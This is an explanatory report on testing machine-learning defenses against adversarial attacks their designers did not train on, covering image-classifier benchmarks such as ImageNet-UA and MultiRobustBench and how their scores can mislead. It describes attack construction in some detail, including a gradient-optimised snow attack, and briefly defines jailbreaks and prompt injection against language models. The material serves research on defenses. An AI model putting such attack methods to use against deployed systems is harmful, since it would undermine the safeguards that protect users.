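# Robustness to attacks not seen in training: how it is tested, and how far defenses have come since 2021

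## What the 2021 paper asked for, and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when someone deliberately designs its inputs to make it fail. The field developed around image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, and now also covers language models and the software agents built on them. Most defenses prepare a system for attacks that researchers already know. Robustness to unseen attacks is harder to achieve because the defense must also work against attacks its designers never used.

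*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) listed robustness to unseen attacks as an open problem and suggested that the field study attacks "whose specifications are not known beforehand". It set no numerical target and prescribed no test, so judging whether the field has done what the paper suggested first requires defining what counts as an unseen attack.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

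An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, chose this broad definition because much of the literature uses the term only for a correctly classified picture with a small change, often too small for a person to notice. The narrower sense goes back to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that such changes could make a state-of-the-art classifier mislabel a picture.

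A toy example shows how a change that nobody notices can flip a classifier's answer. The classifier takes a picture of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. One cat picture has a total of +5. An attacker who may shift each pixel by at most 0.01, one per cent of the range, darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10, to −5, so the output changes to "dog". Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by about 0.1.

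In symbols, a change η moves the score from w·x to w·x + w·η, where w holds the weights and x the pixels. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, η = ε·sign(w) raises the score the most, and its negative lowers it the most. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sets out this argument, which comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Their paper *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned it into an attack on real networks, the fast gradient sign method, which finds the direction in which each pixel raises the model's error and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Real networks are not linear, though. Tests in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random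 one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. The toy sum shows how small changes add up, but it doesn't fully explain why networks fail.

The toy attacker's attack is norm-bounded, which means it may use any change whose norm stays within a fixed limit. The L∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest entry, here 0.01. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, here √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. Researchers use the limit as a poor stand-in for "a person would not notice". Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but, for most pictures, large in any of these norms. A single sharp edge between black and white gives that shift an L∞ norm of 1, a hundred times what the toy attacker is allowed.

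A norm bound is only one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker may change, know and query, and of what counts as success. Success can mean one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). With white-box access the attacker has the model's internals and its training data. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. As for the inputs themselves, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five degrees of freedom:

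- a change to a given input that nobody can distinguish from the original;
- any change to a given input that preserves its content;
- any input that looks unsuspicious to a person;
- any input that carries a required content or payload, such as an advertisement or working malware;
- any input at all.

They found that well over fifty defense papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker is given a randomly drawn picture and may change it only within a norm bound. They also looked for a real product or service in which the attacker would need the changed picture to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example.

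### Adversarial training and where its promise stops

The best-known defense from that narrow setting is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

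In this formula, x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that increases the loss on x the most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses θ to minimize the average loss under these attacks.

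Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. It starts from a point inside S, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back into S if it is outside, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method is the same idea with a single step. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, their trained network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% against black-box attacks. These figures are from 2017 and are now only of historical interest.

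The formula has lasted because it states a guarantee. If the loss is small for every δ in S, no allowed attack can fool the model. Confirming this requires finding the worst δ, and there is no proof that a gradient search has found it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on sample pictures and found that the resulting losses were close together. This is reassuring, but they concede that it does not rule out isolated values of δ with much higher loss.

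S itself is the more serious restriction for unseen attacks. A noticeably rotated picture will usually lie far outside a small L∞ ball, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, however well the training went. Mądry and colleagues knew this and suggested richer notions of perceptual similarity as a direction for later work.

### The text of 2021

Section 2.2 of the 2021 paper begins with companies that use neural networks to detect intruders or malware. These systems fail if adversaries can evade the networks by adapting their behavior. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that defenses were "struggling to keep pace with attacks". They also criticized the research for mostly studying attackers who must cause a misclassification under a small norm limit. They accepted that simplified problems help to drive progress, but advised against focusing too heavily on any one simplification.

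As alternatives, the 2021 paper proposed attacks that are perceptible or whose specifications the defender does not know in advance. Malware only has to get past the detector, for example, so its author has no reason to make it almost indistinguishable from a harmless program. Similarly, the operator of a copyright detector cannot assume that pirates will make only tiny pixel changes, because they can also rotate the image or distort it in some new way.

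Gilmer and colleagues, whose work the 2021 paper cites, describe real counterparts to both examples. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the video or re-film a television screen, and their viewers gladly put up with it. Malware authors already ship programs that carry encrypted payloads and rewrite their own decryption routines. Neither group behaves like the attacker in the standard rules. Gilmer and colleagues also criticize the much-used example of a subtly altered stop sign, since a vandal who wants to confuse a self-driving car can knock the sign over.

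The rest of section 2.2 lists things to try. Hendrycks and colleagues note that attackers often lack full access to a model, so defending a private model against attackers who can make few or no queries may be practical. They suggest that a car with several cameras could check for inconsistencies between them. Existing defenses are typically static, they write, and future ones could evolve while in use to counter adversaries who adapt. They also mention more and better data, new architectures, new losses and formal certification. Finally, they propose detecting adversarial anomalies or having the model assign them low confidence.

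A figure near the start of the robustness chapter summarizes the adversarial part as two goals, "Handle diverse perceptible attacks" and "Detect unforeseen attacks". For a classifier, handling a perceptible attack means still giving the right answer. For unforeseen attacks the figure lists only detection, so a model that reliably notices a strange input and declines to answer could be said to meet that goal. The text of section 2.2 is broader. It includes attacks with unknown specifications in a general call for robustness, which suggests that models should also answer correctly under those attacks.

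Perceptible and unforeseen are also different properties, which the text joins with an "or". Adversarial snow is perceptible, but it is no longer unforeseen once a developer has trained a classifier on pictures covered in it. A tiny change measured by a norm the developer never considered is unforeseen and may be imperceptible.

Elsewhere, the paper gives two reasons to work on unseen attacks. The chapter on monitoring argues that malicious users have an incentive to use novel strategies, because defenders can spot and stop familiar ones far more easily. An appendix that rates how neglected each problem is places adversarial robustness as a whole among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, but calls robustness to unforeseen adversaries "fairly neglected".

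*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a contest with no norm limit. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the code and the trained model, and could submit any picture, including one drawn from scratch. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture was plainly a bird or plainly a bicycle, but the model confidently gave the other label. A single such picture would break the defense, and the first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. To keep a model from winning by abstaining on everything, it would have to label at least 80% of a set of clean pictures correctly.

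The organizers planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks and predicted that many defenses would overfit to those three, on purpose or by accident, and fail against any others. The same prediction applies to every fixed list of test attacks published since.

### Unseen by whom

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) announced the project that later grew into the ImageNet-UA benchmark. Hendrycks and Steinhardt, two of the 2021 paper's four authors, had worked on the technical paper behind the announcement. It describes unforeseen attacks as attacks "not seen during training". This definition is nearly right, but it lets a developer keep an attack out of training and still use it to choose between trained models.

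*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that scores defenses on many attacks, closed the loophole by defining "knowledge sets". K is the set of attacks that can occur at test time, and K_learner is the set of attacks about which the defender uses any information to produce the final model. These definitions give three situations.

| Defender's knowledge | Relation of the two sets | Example |
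|---|---|---|
| Full | K and K_learner are the same | The developer trains on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and the tester uses those three |
| Partial | They overlap but differ | The developer knows norm-bounded attacks, and the attacker may use anything that leaves the picture recognizable |
| None | They have no attack in common | The developer prepares for imperceptible changes, and the attacker pastes a visible patch onto the picture |

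"None" here means that whatever the defender knows about attacks is irrelevant, not that the defender knows nothing. Dai and colleagues place the problem of unforeseen attacks under partial knowledge, which they regard as the realistic case for image classification because attackers can still use known attacks and people will invent others.

When the defender has partial knowledge of the test attacks, the test set includes attacks that the defender trained on, which inflates the average score. If a defense reaches 80% accuracy on each of three attack types it trained on and 20% on each of six others, its average is 40% over all nine types but 20% over the unseen ones, and only the 20% figure is relevant to what the 2021 paper asked for.

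An attack type counts as unseen if the defender did not use it to design, train or tune the defense, regardless of the attack's age. A warping attack from 2018 can be unseen for a defense built this year. It is still a weaker test than an attack invented after the defense is finished, because a developer who has read the literature may favor methods that happen to suit the published attacks. Researchers hold out known attacks because they cannot test on future ones.

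### Three things people call a new attack

Claims about unseen attacks often run together three different situations, and the evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

The mildest kind of unseen attack is a stronger version of a known one. Dai and colleagues give the example of a model trained against L2 changes of up to 0.50 that meets a change of 0.51. The larger change is technically outside what the defender prepared for, but robustness should decline only gradually just past the training limit. An attack can also become stronger within the old limit because someone finds a better way to search for changes that fool the model. That attack is not unseen, and a defense that fails against it never had the robustness reported for it. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defenses that later evaluations, all by Carlini, Wagner and Athalye in various combinations, showed to be weaker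 than claimed.

A new attack type changes only how the attacker alters the input. The attacker still starts from a picture that the model gets right, still has to keep it recognizable, and still wants a wrong label. But the attacker warps or rotates the picture instead of adding the noise the developer expected. Brown and colleagues observe that defending against small changes to all the pixels does not protect against small rotations.

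Under a new threat model, the attacker's goal, access or freedom also changes. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no starting picture, so the idea of a small change does not apply. A defense built for attackers who can only send queries faces a new threat model if the model's weights leak. For language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections are separate threat models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has told it to refuse. In a prompt injection, text in a web page or an email makes the model follow instructions from someone with no authority over it. The two may share wording and technique, but they involve different attackers and victims.

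Authors often use "threat model" to mean a type of attack. Dai and colleagues, for example, write of an "L2 threat model" and an "L∞ threat model". So a defense advertised as covering unseen threat models may have been tested only against new kinds of distortion.

The 2021 paper's examples go beyond the mildest kind of unseen attack, a perturbation with a slightly larger norm than those seen in training. Rotating a copyrighted image is a new attack type, and writing malware without regard to any harmless original is a new threat model. Nothing in section 2.2 suggests that withstanding slightly larger perturbations would be enough.

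### Four checks

To judge a defense, or the field, one needs something to measure. The request breaks down into four checks:

1. average robustness over unseen attack types;
2. robustness to the worst unseen type;
3. robustness to an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against the particular defense under test;
4. detection of unseen attacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote no such list, and the four have unequal support in their text.

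The 2021 paper gives detection the most attention. It is one of the figure's two goals, and the closing lines of section 2.2 return to it. The chapter on monitoring adds that a useful detector must catch most anomalies without raising so many false alarms that its operators start ignoring them. Brown and colleagues built the same condition into their contest with the 80% rule. A detection rate is therefore of very little use without a false-alarm rate. The 2021 paper also proposes adapting at test time, but this report does not check that separately because it is a means of defense, and if it works, the other measurements should show it.

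Averaging over unseen types is an interpretation. The figure refers to "diverse" attacks and the text to unknown specifications, but neither passage mentions an average. An average over many held-out types is the obvious way to measure this, and it is the right measure if the defender knows how often the attacker will pick each attack. Dai and colleagues define an expected error for exactly that situation.

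The unseen attack type that a defense handles worst needs its own check, because an attacker who can try several methods will keep the one that works. This too is an interpretation, though it follows closely from the malware example, where the attacker needs only one successful evasion. Average and worst-case results can differ widely. In 2023, Dai and colleagues found defenses with respectable averages, but none that beat random guessing in the worst case. It makes sense to look at both measures, because a single attack that no known method can resist will give every defense the same low worst-case score.

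Of the tests on this list, the adaptive attack has the least support in the 2021 paper's wording. Section 2.2 mentions adaptive adversaries only as something that evolving defenses might combat, and cites a paper on adaptive attacks for its remark that defenses were falling behind. It never asks for an adaptive test. The test still belongs on the list because, as Gilmer and colleagues explain, it matters who moves first. If the attacker must first commit to a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model, that procedure produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can then collect samples, train on them, or learn to recognize them statistically. Several detectors looked good against such fixed attacks but broke when Carlini and Wagner let the attack depend on the detector.

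Whether an attack is "unseen" depends on what the defender knew about it. This is separate from whether the attack is "adaptive", which depends on what the attacker knows about the defense. A defense can withstand ten held-out distortions that nobody tuned against it and still fail against a familiar attack run by someone who has read the defense's code.

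## Choosing held-out attacks and computing a score

Measuring robustness to unseen attack types requires a set of attacks that the defender has not used and a rule for combining many accuracies into one number. Two public benchmarks for image classifiers provide both. ImageNet-UA tests models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and MultiRobustBench tests them on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The headline result is 27.7 for ImageNet-UA, while MultiRobustBench has two, 67.76 and 3.30. These numbers differ so much largely because they measure different things.

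ImageNet-UA began with a 2019 OpenAI project and has two versions under the same title. Kang, Sun and colleagues built the first, which has six held-out attacks. In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues replaced it with a larger set of attacks and a simpler score.

### How to turn snow into an attack

Random snow on a photograph makes a classifier's job harder, but it is not an attack, because nobody has adjusted the flakes to do the most damage. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote a program that draws snow from a list of numbers, and they let the attacker tune the numbers. All their attacks have the same form:

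$$x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original picture, A is the drawing program, and δ holds the hidden variables, the numbers the program uses to produce the picture. In the min-max formula for adversarial training, δ was the change to the pixels. Now the limit ε applies to the hidden variables, so the finished picture may be far from the original in any pixel norm.

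For snow, the program starts from a grid that is zero almost everywhere. Each non-zero entry is a flake, and its value is the flake's intensity. A filter spreads every entry into a visible flake, and the program lays the result over the photograph. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent on the intensities instead of the pixels:

1. Draw the snow with the current intensities and run the classifier on the picture.
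2. Work backwards through the classifier and the drawing program to find how the loss would change with each intensity.
3. Move the intensities a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If their L2 norm now exceeds the limit, scale them back.
5. Repeat, 100 times in the case of snow.

The second step requires the drawing program to be differentiable, meaning that a small change in a hidden variable produces a small, computable change in the picture. JPEG compression is a problem because it rounds its coefficients, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted earlier work that gets around the rounding.

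The Elastic attack warps the picture. Its hidden variables form a field V with one vector for each pixel, and the pixel at (i, j) takes the color that the original had at (i, j) + V(i, j). If that location falls between pixels, the attack blends the colors of the nearest ones. It also smooths the field so that neighboring pixels move together and the picture looks bent instead of scrambled.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from optimizing the hidden variables. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, still labels 55.2% of the pictures correctly when the hidden variables are random, but only 1.6% after the attacker has optimized them. Optimization can also change how models rank. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 does worse than the standard model under random distortions (43.2%) but better under optimized ones (13.9%), so a tester who used random snow would have chosen the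 model that is weaker against optimized attacks. Trying many random settings is also less effective than using gradients. In one comparison, a random grid search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%.

A snow attack can be stronger even when the snow is fainter. In the first version of the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that optimization made the flakes fainter, and that the faint flakes caused more errors than heavy random snowfall.

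### The eight test attacks

| Attack | What it does to the picture | What the attacker tunes |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Adds distortions like those of compression | The coefficients of the compressed image |
| Elastic | Bends it locally | The field of displacements |
| Wood | Lays rings like wood grain over it | The inputs to the waves that draw the rings |
| Glitch | Greys it, cuts it into horizontal bars and adds colored fuzz | The shift of the color channels within each bar |
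| Kaleidoscope | Overlays randomly colored polygons | The color inside each polygon and the brightness of its border pixels |
| Pixel | Makes it blocky | The degree of pixelation in each block |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | The intensity of each flake |
| Gabor | Covers it with patterned noise | The sparse array that generates the noise |

Kaufmann and colleagues chose these eight from nineteen attacks, eighteen of which they had designed themselves, because the eight were diverse and worked against models of all sizes. Developers may use the other eleven, which include fog, blur and whirlpools, to tune a defense's settings, just as ordinary machine learning uses a validation set separate from the test set. The separation isn't perfect, because whirlpools and Elastic both move pixels around, so a developer who tunes against whirlpools also learns something about Elastic.

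The rules forbid developers from using the eight test attacks in any way. The first version only advised against adversarial training on its six attacks, so developers could still use them to choose between models. The new ban depends on developers' honesty, because the attack code is public and anyone can run the benchmark. A second rule requires developers to let the attacker compute gradients. Without it, a defense could score well by making the search for adversarial examples fail, even though the examples still existed.

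Each attack comes in three strengths, set by ε. The values are 10, 15 and 25 for Snow, and 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for Elastic. They can't be compared across attacks, because ε limits flakes in Snow and arrows in Elastic. Kaufmann and colleagues report most of their results at the medium strength.

They also paid people to label the images, to check that the attacks left the pictures recognizable. Raters chose from a list of labels or marked a picture as too corrupted, and the majority of four raters decided. They labeled 95.4% of clean pictures correctly. For attacked pictures, the paper reports an average of 91.2%, though the plain mean of its eight rows is 90.8%. Raters were right on at least 90% of pictures for every attack except Glitch, where they labeled 80.2% correctly and marked another 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous. A classifier should not lose credit for Glitch pictures that people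 can't read either.

The raters had an easier task than the models because they knew from their instructions that one of the listed labels was in the picture, but the gap between people and models is too large to come from that alone. The study was meant to validate the medium strength, so a poor score at high strength is harder to interpret.

### The earlier score: dividing by a specialist

An accuracy of 40% may be excellent against one attack and poor against another, so Kang and colleagues compared each defense with a model adversarially trained on the attack being tested. They used six held-out attacks, each at six strengths, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet: L1 noise (which limits the sum of the pixel changes), Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

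For an attack A at strength ε, they define the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), as the best accuracy that any ResNet-50 trained against A reaches. The specialist may have trained at a different strength, because that sometimes works better. The robustness of a defense to one attack is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

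and the overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the six UAR values.

Against Snow, the specialists reached 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2% at the six strengths, which add up to 409.1. A defense that got 75, 65, 50, 25, 10 and 5%, a total of 230, would have a UAR for Snow of 100 × 230/409.1, or about 56. The same total against JPEG would give about 65, because the JPEG specialists' accuracies add up to only 356.2, with just 1.1% at the strongest setting.

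In that version, the best mUAR was 50.9, compared with 14.0 for an undefended model. So on attacks it had not trained on, the best defense had about half the accuracy of the specialists. Each specialist's UAR on its own attack was above 80, and often above 90.

Because the formula adds up the accuracies before dividing, the strongest settings have little effect on the score. A defense whose accuracy fell to zero at the strongest JPEG setting would lose about a third of a point compared with a specialist. A defense can therefore have a respectable mUAR even if its accuracy collapses under heavy attack.

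The method also requires choosing the six strengths carefully. Kang and colleagues set the lower end where a specialist does almost as well as a model on clean pictures, and the upper end where the specialist's accuracy drops below 25% or people become confused. Between the two, they picked the six strengths whose specialist accuracies best matched those for L∞ noise. The match is rough, as the Fog specialist still had 64.7% accuracy at the top strength.

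### The 2023 score: a plain mean

Kaufmann and colleagues dropped the specialists. Their score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the mean accuracy over the eight test attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A)$$

The table shows medium-strength results for two models from the paper's baseline table, next to the human raters' results. DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabeled images, had the highest UA2 of all the models tested. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a modern convolutional network. All figures are percentages.

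| Attack | DINOv2 | ConvNeXt-V2-large | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 14.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
| Elastic | 42.6 | 39.1 | 92.0 |
| Wood | 39.7 | 34.4 | 91.4 |
| Glitch | 17.7 | 21.4 | 80.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 46.2 | 16.1 | 93.0 |
| Pixel | 17.2 | 15.5 | 92.6 |
| Snow | 14.2 | 4.0 | 90.0 |
| Gabor | 29.9 | 23.1 | 93.4 |
| **Mean of the eight** | **27.7** | **19.2** | **90.8** |
| Lowest | 14.2 | 0.0 | 80.2 |
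| No attack | 86.1 | 87.3 | 95.4 |

The eight accuracies for DINOv2 sum to 221.8, for a mean of 27.7. (Another table in the same paper gives 27.2, which doesn't match these columns.) Those for ConvNeXt-V2-large sum to 153.6, for a mean of 19.2. Without an attack, ConvNeXt-V2-large is slightly more accurate than DINOv2, but its mean accuracy under attack is about two thirds of DINOv2's, and it gets almost nothing right against the JPEG attack.

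UA2 takes little compute, because a tester doesn't have to train a specialist for each attack, and it is easy to interpret as an accuracy. But it doesn't show what accuracy is achievable. DINOv2's 17.2% on Pixel could be near the limit of known methods or far below it. The human raters' results show that the information is still in the picture, but not whether anyone knows how to train a model to use it.

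The mean also depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. Across the ten models in the baseline table, accuracy ranges from 0.0 to 52.6% against JPEG but only from 0.4 to 23.8% against Glitch, so JPEG affects the ranking much more. One vision transformer, adversarially trained on L∞ noise, has a UA2 of 25.8, 1.9 points behind DINOv2. Without JPEG, the attack on which this transformer is most accurate, the gap grows to 7.7 points.

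### When the attacker can choose

UA2 averages scores across eight attack types, and each score estimates the worst case within its type. This corresponds to an odd sort of attacker, who picks a type at random and then optimizes as hard as possible within it, whereas a real attacker with all eight programs will use whichever works.

If the attacker must use one attack type for all pictures, the relevant number is the lowest column, which for DINOv2 is Snow, at 14.2%. An attacker who can choose a type for each picture does at least as well, and usually better, because different attacks fail on different pictures.

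A model might be tested on ten pictures under three attacks. It gets pictures 1, 2 and 3 right under snow, pictures 3, 4, 5 and 6 right under warping, and pictures 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 right under JPEG distortion. The accuracies are 30, 40 and 50%, with a mean of 40% and a minimum of 30%. But the model gets only picture 3 right under all three attacks, so its accuracy is 10% against an attacker who picks the best attack for each picture.

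In general,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{A} c_{A,i} \;\le\; \min_{A} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{A,i} \;\le\; \text{mean over } A$$

where N is the number of pictures and c is 1 if the model still labels picture i correctly under attack A, and 0 otherwise. The column accuracies don't determine the left-hand figure. For DINOv2 it could be anything from 0 to 14.2%. If surviving Snow and surviving JPEG were independent, those two attacks alone would bring it down to about 2%. The true value is probably higher than independence suggests, since some pictures are easy under almost any distortion. For ConvNeXt-V2-large there is nothing left to estimate, as JPEG alone already brings it to 0.0%.

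Dai and colleagues call the left-hand figure the accuracy on the union of attacks. They note that papers often report it, but for only a few attacks at one strength each. They object that a single attack no defense can resist gives every defense the same low score, which is a fair objection if the aim is to compare defenses. But someone deciding whether to deploy a defense still needs the union figure, because an attacker can use whichever attack works.

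### MultiRobustBench

Dai and colleagues built MultiRobustBench to rank defenses by both average and worst-case performance across nine attack types. Three add noise within an L1, L2 or L∞ limit, two perturb the coefficients of a JPEG-compressed picture, two (StAdv and Elastic) displace pixels, and one (ReColor) shifts colors. The last limits changes by LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations and tracks human perception better than the pixel norms do.

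Each type comes at 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks. For each picture and attack type, the tester searches for the smallest strength that causes an error, then uses the results to calculate accuracy at all 20 strengths. Dai and colleagues ran this test on 16 CIFAR-10 models. Most of the strengths are outside the range used in training, even for a familiar attack type. For example, the L2 attacks go up to 2.5, while the models trained on L2 noise were trained at a strength of about 0.5.

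The main score is the competitiveness ratio, which divides the accuracy of a defense on one attack by the accuracy of a specialist on the same attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

P is one attack type at one strength, and acc* is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly on that attack, averaged over three training runs. The average score is the mean of CR over all 180 attacks and the no-attack case. The worst-case score is the lowest of those 181 ratios.

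This score resembles mUAR, the earlier ImageNet-UA score, but the tester divides before averaging, so each attack strength has equal weight. Dai and colleagues criticize mUAR because differences in difficulty between attack types can still bias it. The criticism seems overstated, since mUAR already divides each type's total by the specialists' total. The two scores differ more clearly within a type, where mUAR gives little weight to the strengths at which even specialists do badly.

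The best average ratio on the 2023 leaderboard was 67.76, meaning that the model had, on average, about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy. It had trained on three noise types and so had already seen 16 of the 181 conditions, counting clean pictures. These familiar conditions added little to its score. If it had exactly matched the specialists on those 16, its average over the other 165 would still be about 64.6. The comparison also favors the model because it was larger than the specialists, which are fairly small networks, and had extra training data.

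It was weak against the attacks that move pixels. No defense on the leaderboard averaged more than 38.48 across the strengths of Elastic or 50.35 across those of StAdv.

### What the 3.30 means

The best worst-case ratio was 3.30, achieved by a different model from the one that scored 67.76. The top three models by worst-case ratio ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average.

A ratio of 3.30 means that on its worst attack the defense had 3.30% of the specialist's accuracy. If the specialist got 60% of the pictures right, the defense got about 2%. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best approach's robustness on the worst-case attack as 3.30%, which a reader will take for an accuracy. The actual accuracy must be lower unless the specialist got every picture right.

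The ratio does support the claim that no defense beat random guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing is right 10% of the time under any attack. The highest ratio was 3.30, which means every defense had at most 3.30% accuracy on its worst attack.

The order of the top three models is less certain. The same three led, but in reverse order, when Dai and colleagues instead divided each defense's lowest accuracy by the specialists' lowest accuracy. All the defenses were so close to zero in the worst case that small differences in that ranking mean little.

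### The stability constant

The leaderboard also reports a stability constant, which is meant to show whether robustness declines gradually or falls off a cliff just past what the defender prepared for. It compares an attack that the defender used in training with any other attack of nearly the same difficulty, where difficulty s is the specialist's error rate:

$$L_{\alpha} = \max_{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)| \le \alpha} \frac{|\mathrm{acc}(P_1) - \mathrm{acc}(P_2)|}{|s(P_1) - s(P_2)|}$$

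P₁ is a training attack, P₂ is any other attack in the test, and α is 3%. Suppose the specialists' error rates on two attacks are 40% and 42%, and a defense has 55% accuracy on the first and 15% on the second. The defense loses 40 points of accuracy for a 2-point difference in difficulty, so the value for this pair is 40/2 = 20. The constant is the largest such value over all pairs, and lower is better.

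Published values are far larger than 20. The model with the best average ratio has a constant of 1901.25, and the one with the best worst-case ratio has a constant of 4947. The denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, so two attacks of almost identical difficulty can produce an enormous number. For example, a drop of 49.47 points between attacks that differ by 0.01 in difficulty would give exactly 4947. The constant does reflect a real failure, since accuracy should not halve between equally hard attacks, but its size depends a lot on how close in difficulty two attacks happen to be.

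A good constant can also be misleading. One defense that used no adversarial examples in training has a constant of 1.75. Its only "training attack" is the clean image, and few attacks are almost as easy for a model to handle as a clean image. When Dai and colleagues lowered α to 1%, the model's constant fell to 0. They recommend comparing constants only between models trained on the same attacks.

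### How a good score can mislead

Reporting results at a single attack strength can be misleading. Kang and colleagues describe a model trained on L2 noise that seemed to resist the Elastic attack well at small distortions but lost that robustness at larger ones. An attack that is too weak or too strong also can't distinguish between models, because they all pass or all fail. UA2 at medium strength can have the same problem, so the low and high scores are worth checking too.

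A poor search for adversarial examples makes a defense look better than it is, as happened with DINOv2, the top model on ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked it with L∞ noise of at most 4/255 and measured 15.3% accuracy using projected gradient descent. When they ran two stronger searches from AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, accuracy dropped to 0.0%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on L∞ noise only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

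In the original results, raising the noise limit from 2/255 to 8/255 barely changed DINOv2's accuracy, which went from 16.7 to 14.4%, while the trained ResNet-50 fell from 46.8 to 23.9%. This was a warning sign, because an attack allowed four times as much noise should do much better. If it doesn't, the search has probably got stuck. The eight test attacks behind UA2 all use projected gradient descent, and Kaufmann and colleagues did not repeat them with the stronger searches, so DINOv2's score of 27.7 may be much too high.

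Something similar happened on a smaller scale with MultiRobustBench, when Dai and colleagues trained their own model with an average ratio of 69.14 and called it better than anything on the leaderboard. But they had measured it with a lighter set of norm-bounded attacks to save computing time, and they warn in the same section that such scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

Counting similar attacks as separate types makes a test look more diverse than it is. MultiRobustBench has nine types, but L1, L2 and L∞ noise are closely related, JPEG appears twice, and Elastic is a modified StAdv. If a defense has a ratio of 80 on the three noise types and the two JPEG types, and 30 on the other four, its average is 57.8. If each family counted once (noise, JPEG, displacement, color and LPIPS), the average would be 50. All nine types are also meant to be imperceptible. The leaderboard's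 site offers snow, fog and Gabor noise as extras, but they don't affect the ranking, so the leaderboard is of limited use for the perceptible attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues asked for in 2021.

Some recent papers go further and present closely related attacks as different types. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), a section headed "Generalization Across Attack Types" adds two versions of projected gradient descent, PGD-20 and PGD-100, to AutoAttack. This is a useful check of whether the results depend on the search method, but it doesn't test a different type of attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tests a detector on eight "attack types", most of them variants of the fast gradient sign method. After training on that method alone, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM,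 the least similar of the eight, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 84.39%, compared with an average of 99.25% on the closely related attacks.

The word "unseen" can also refer to something much narrower than a new attack type. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns pasted onto part of a picture. In its unseen setting, the detector trains on some patches and is tested on different ones, so the result shows that it can recognize new examples of a known attack.

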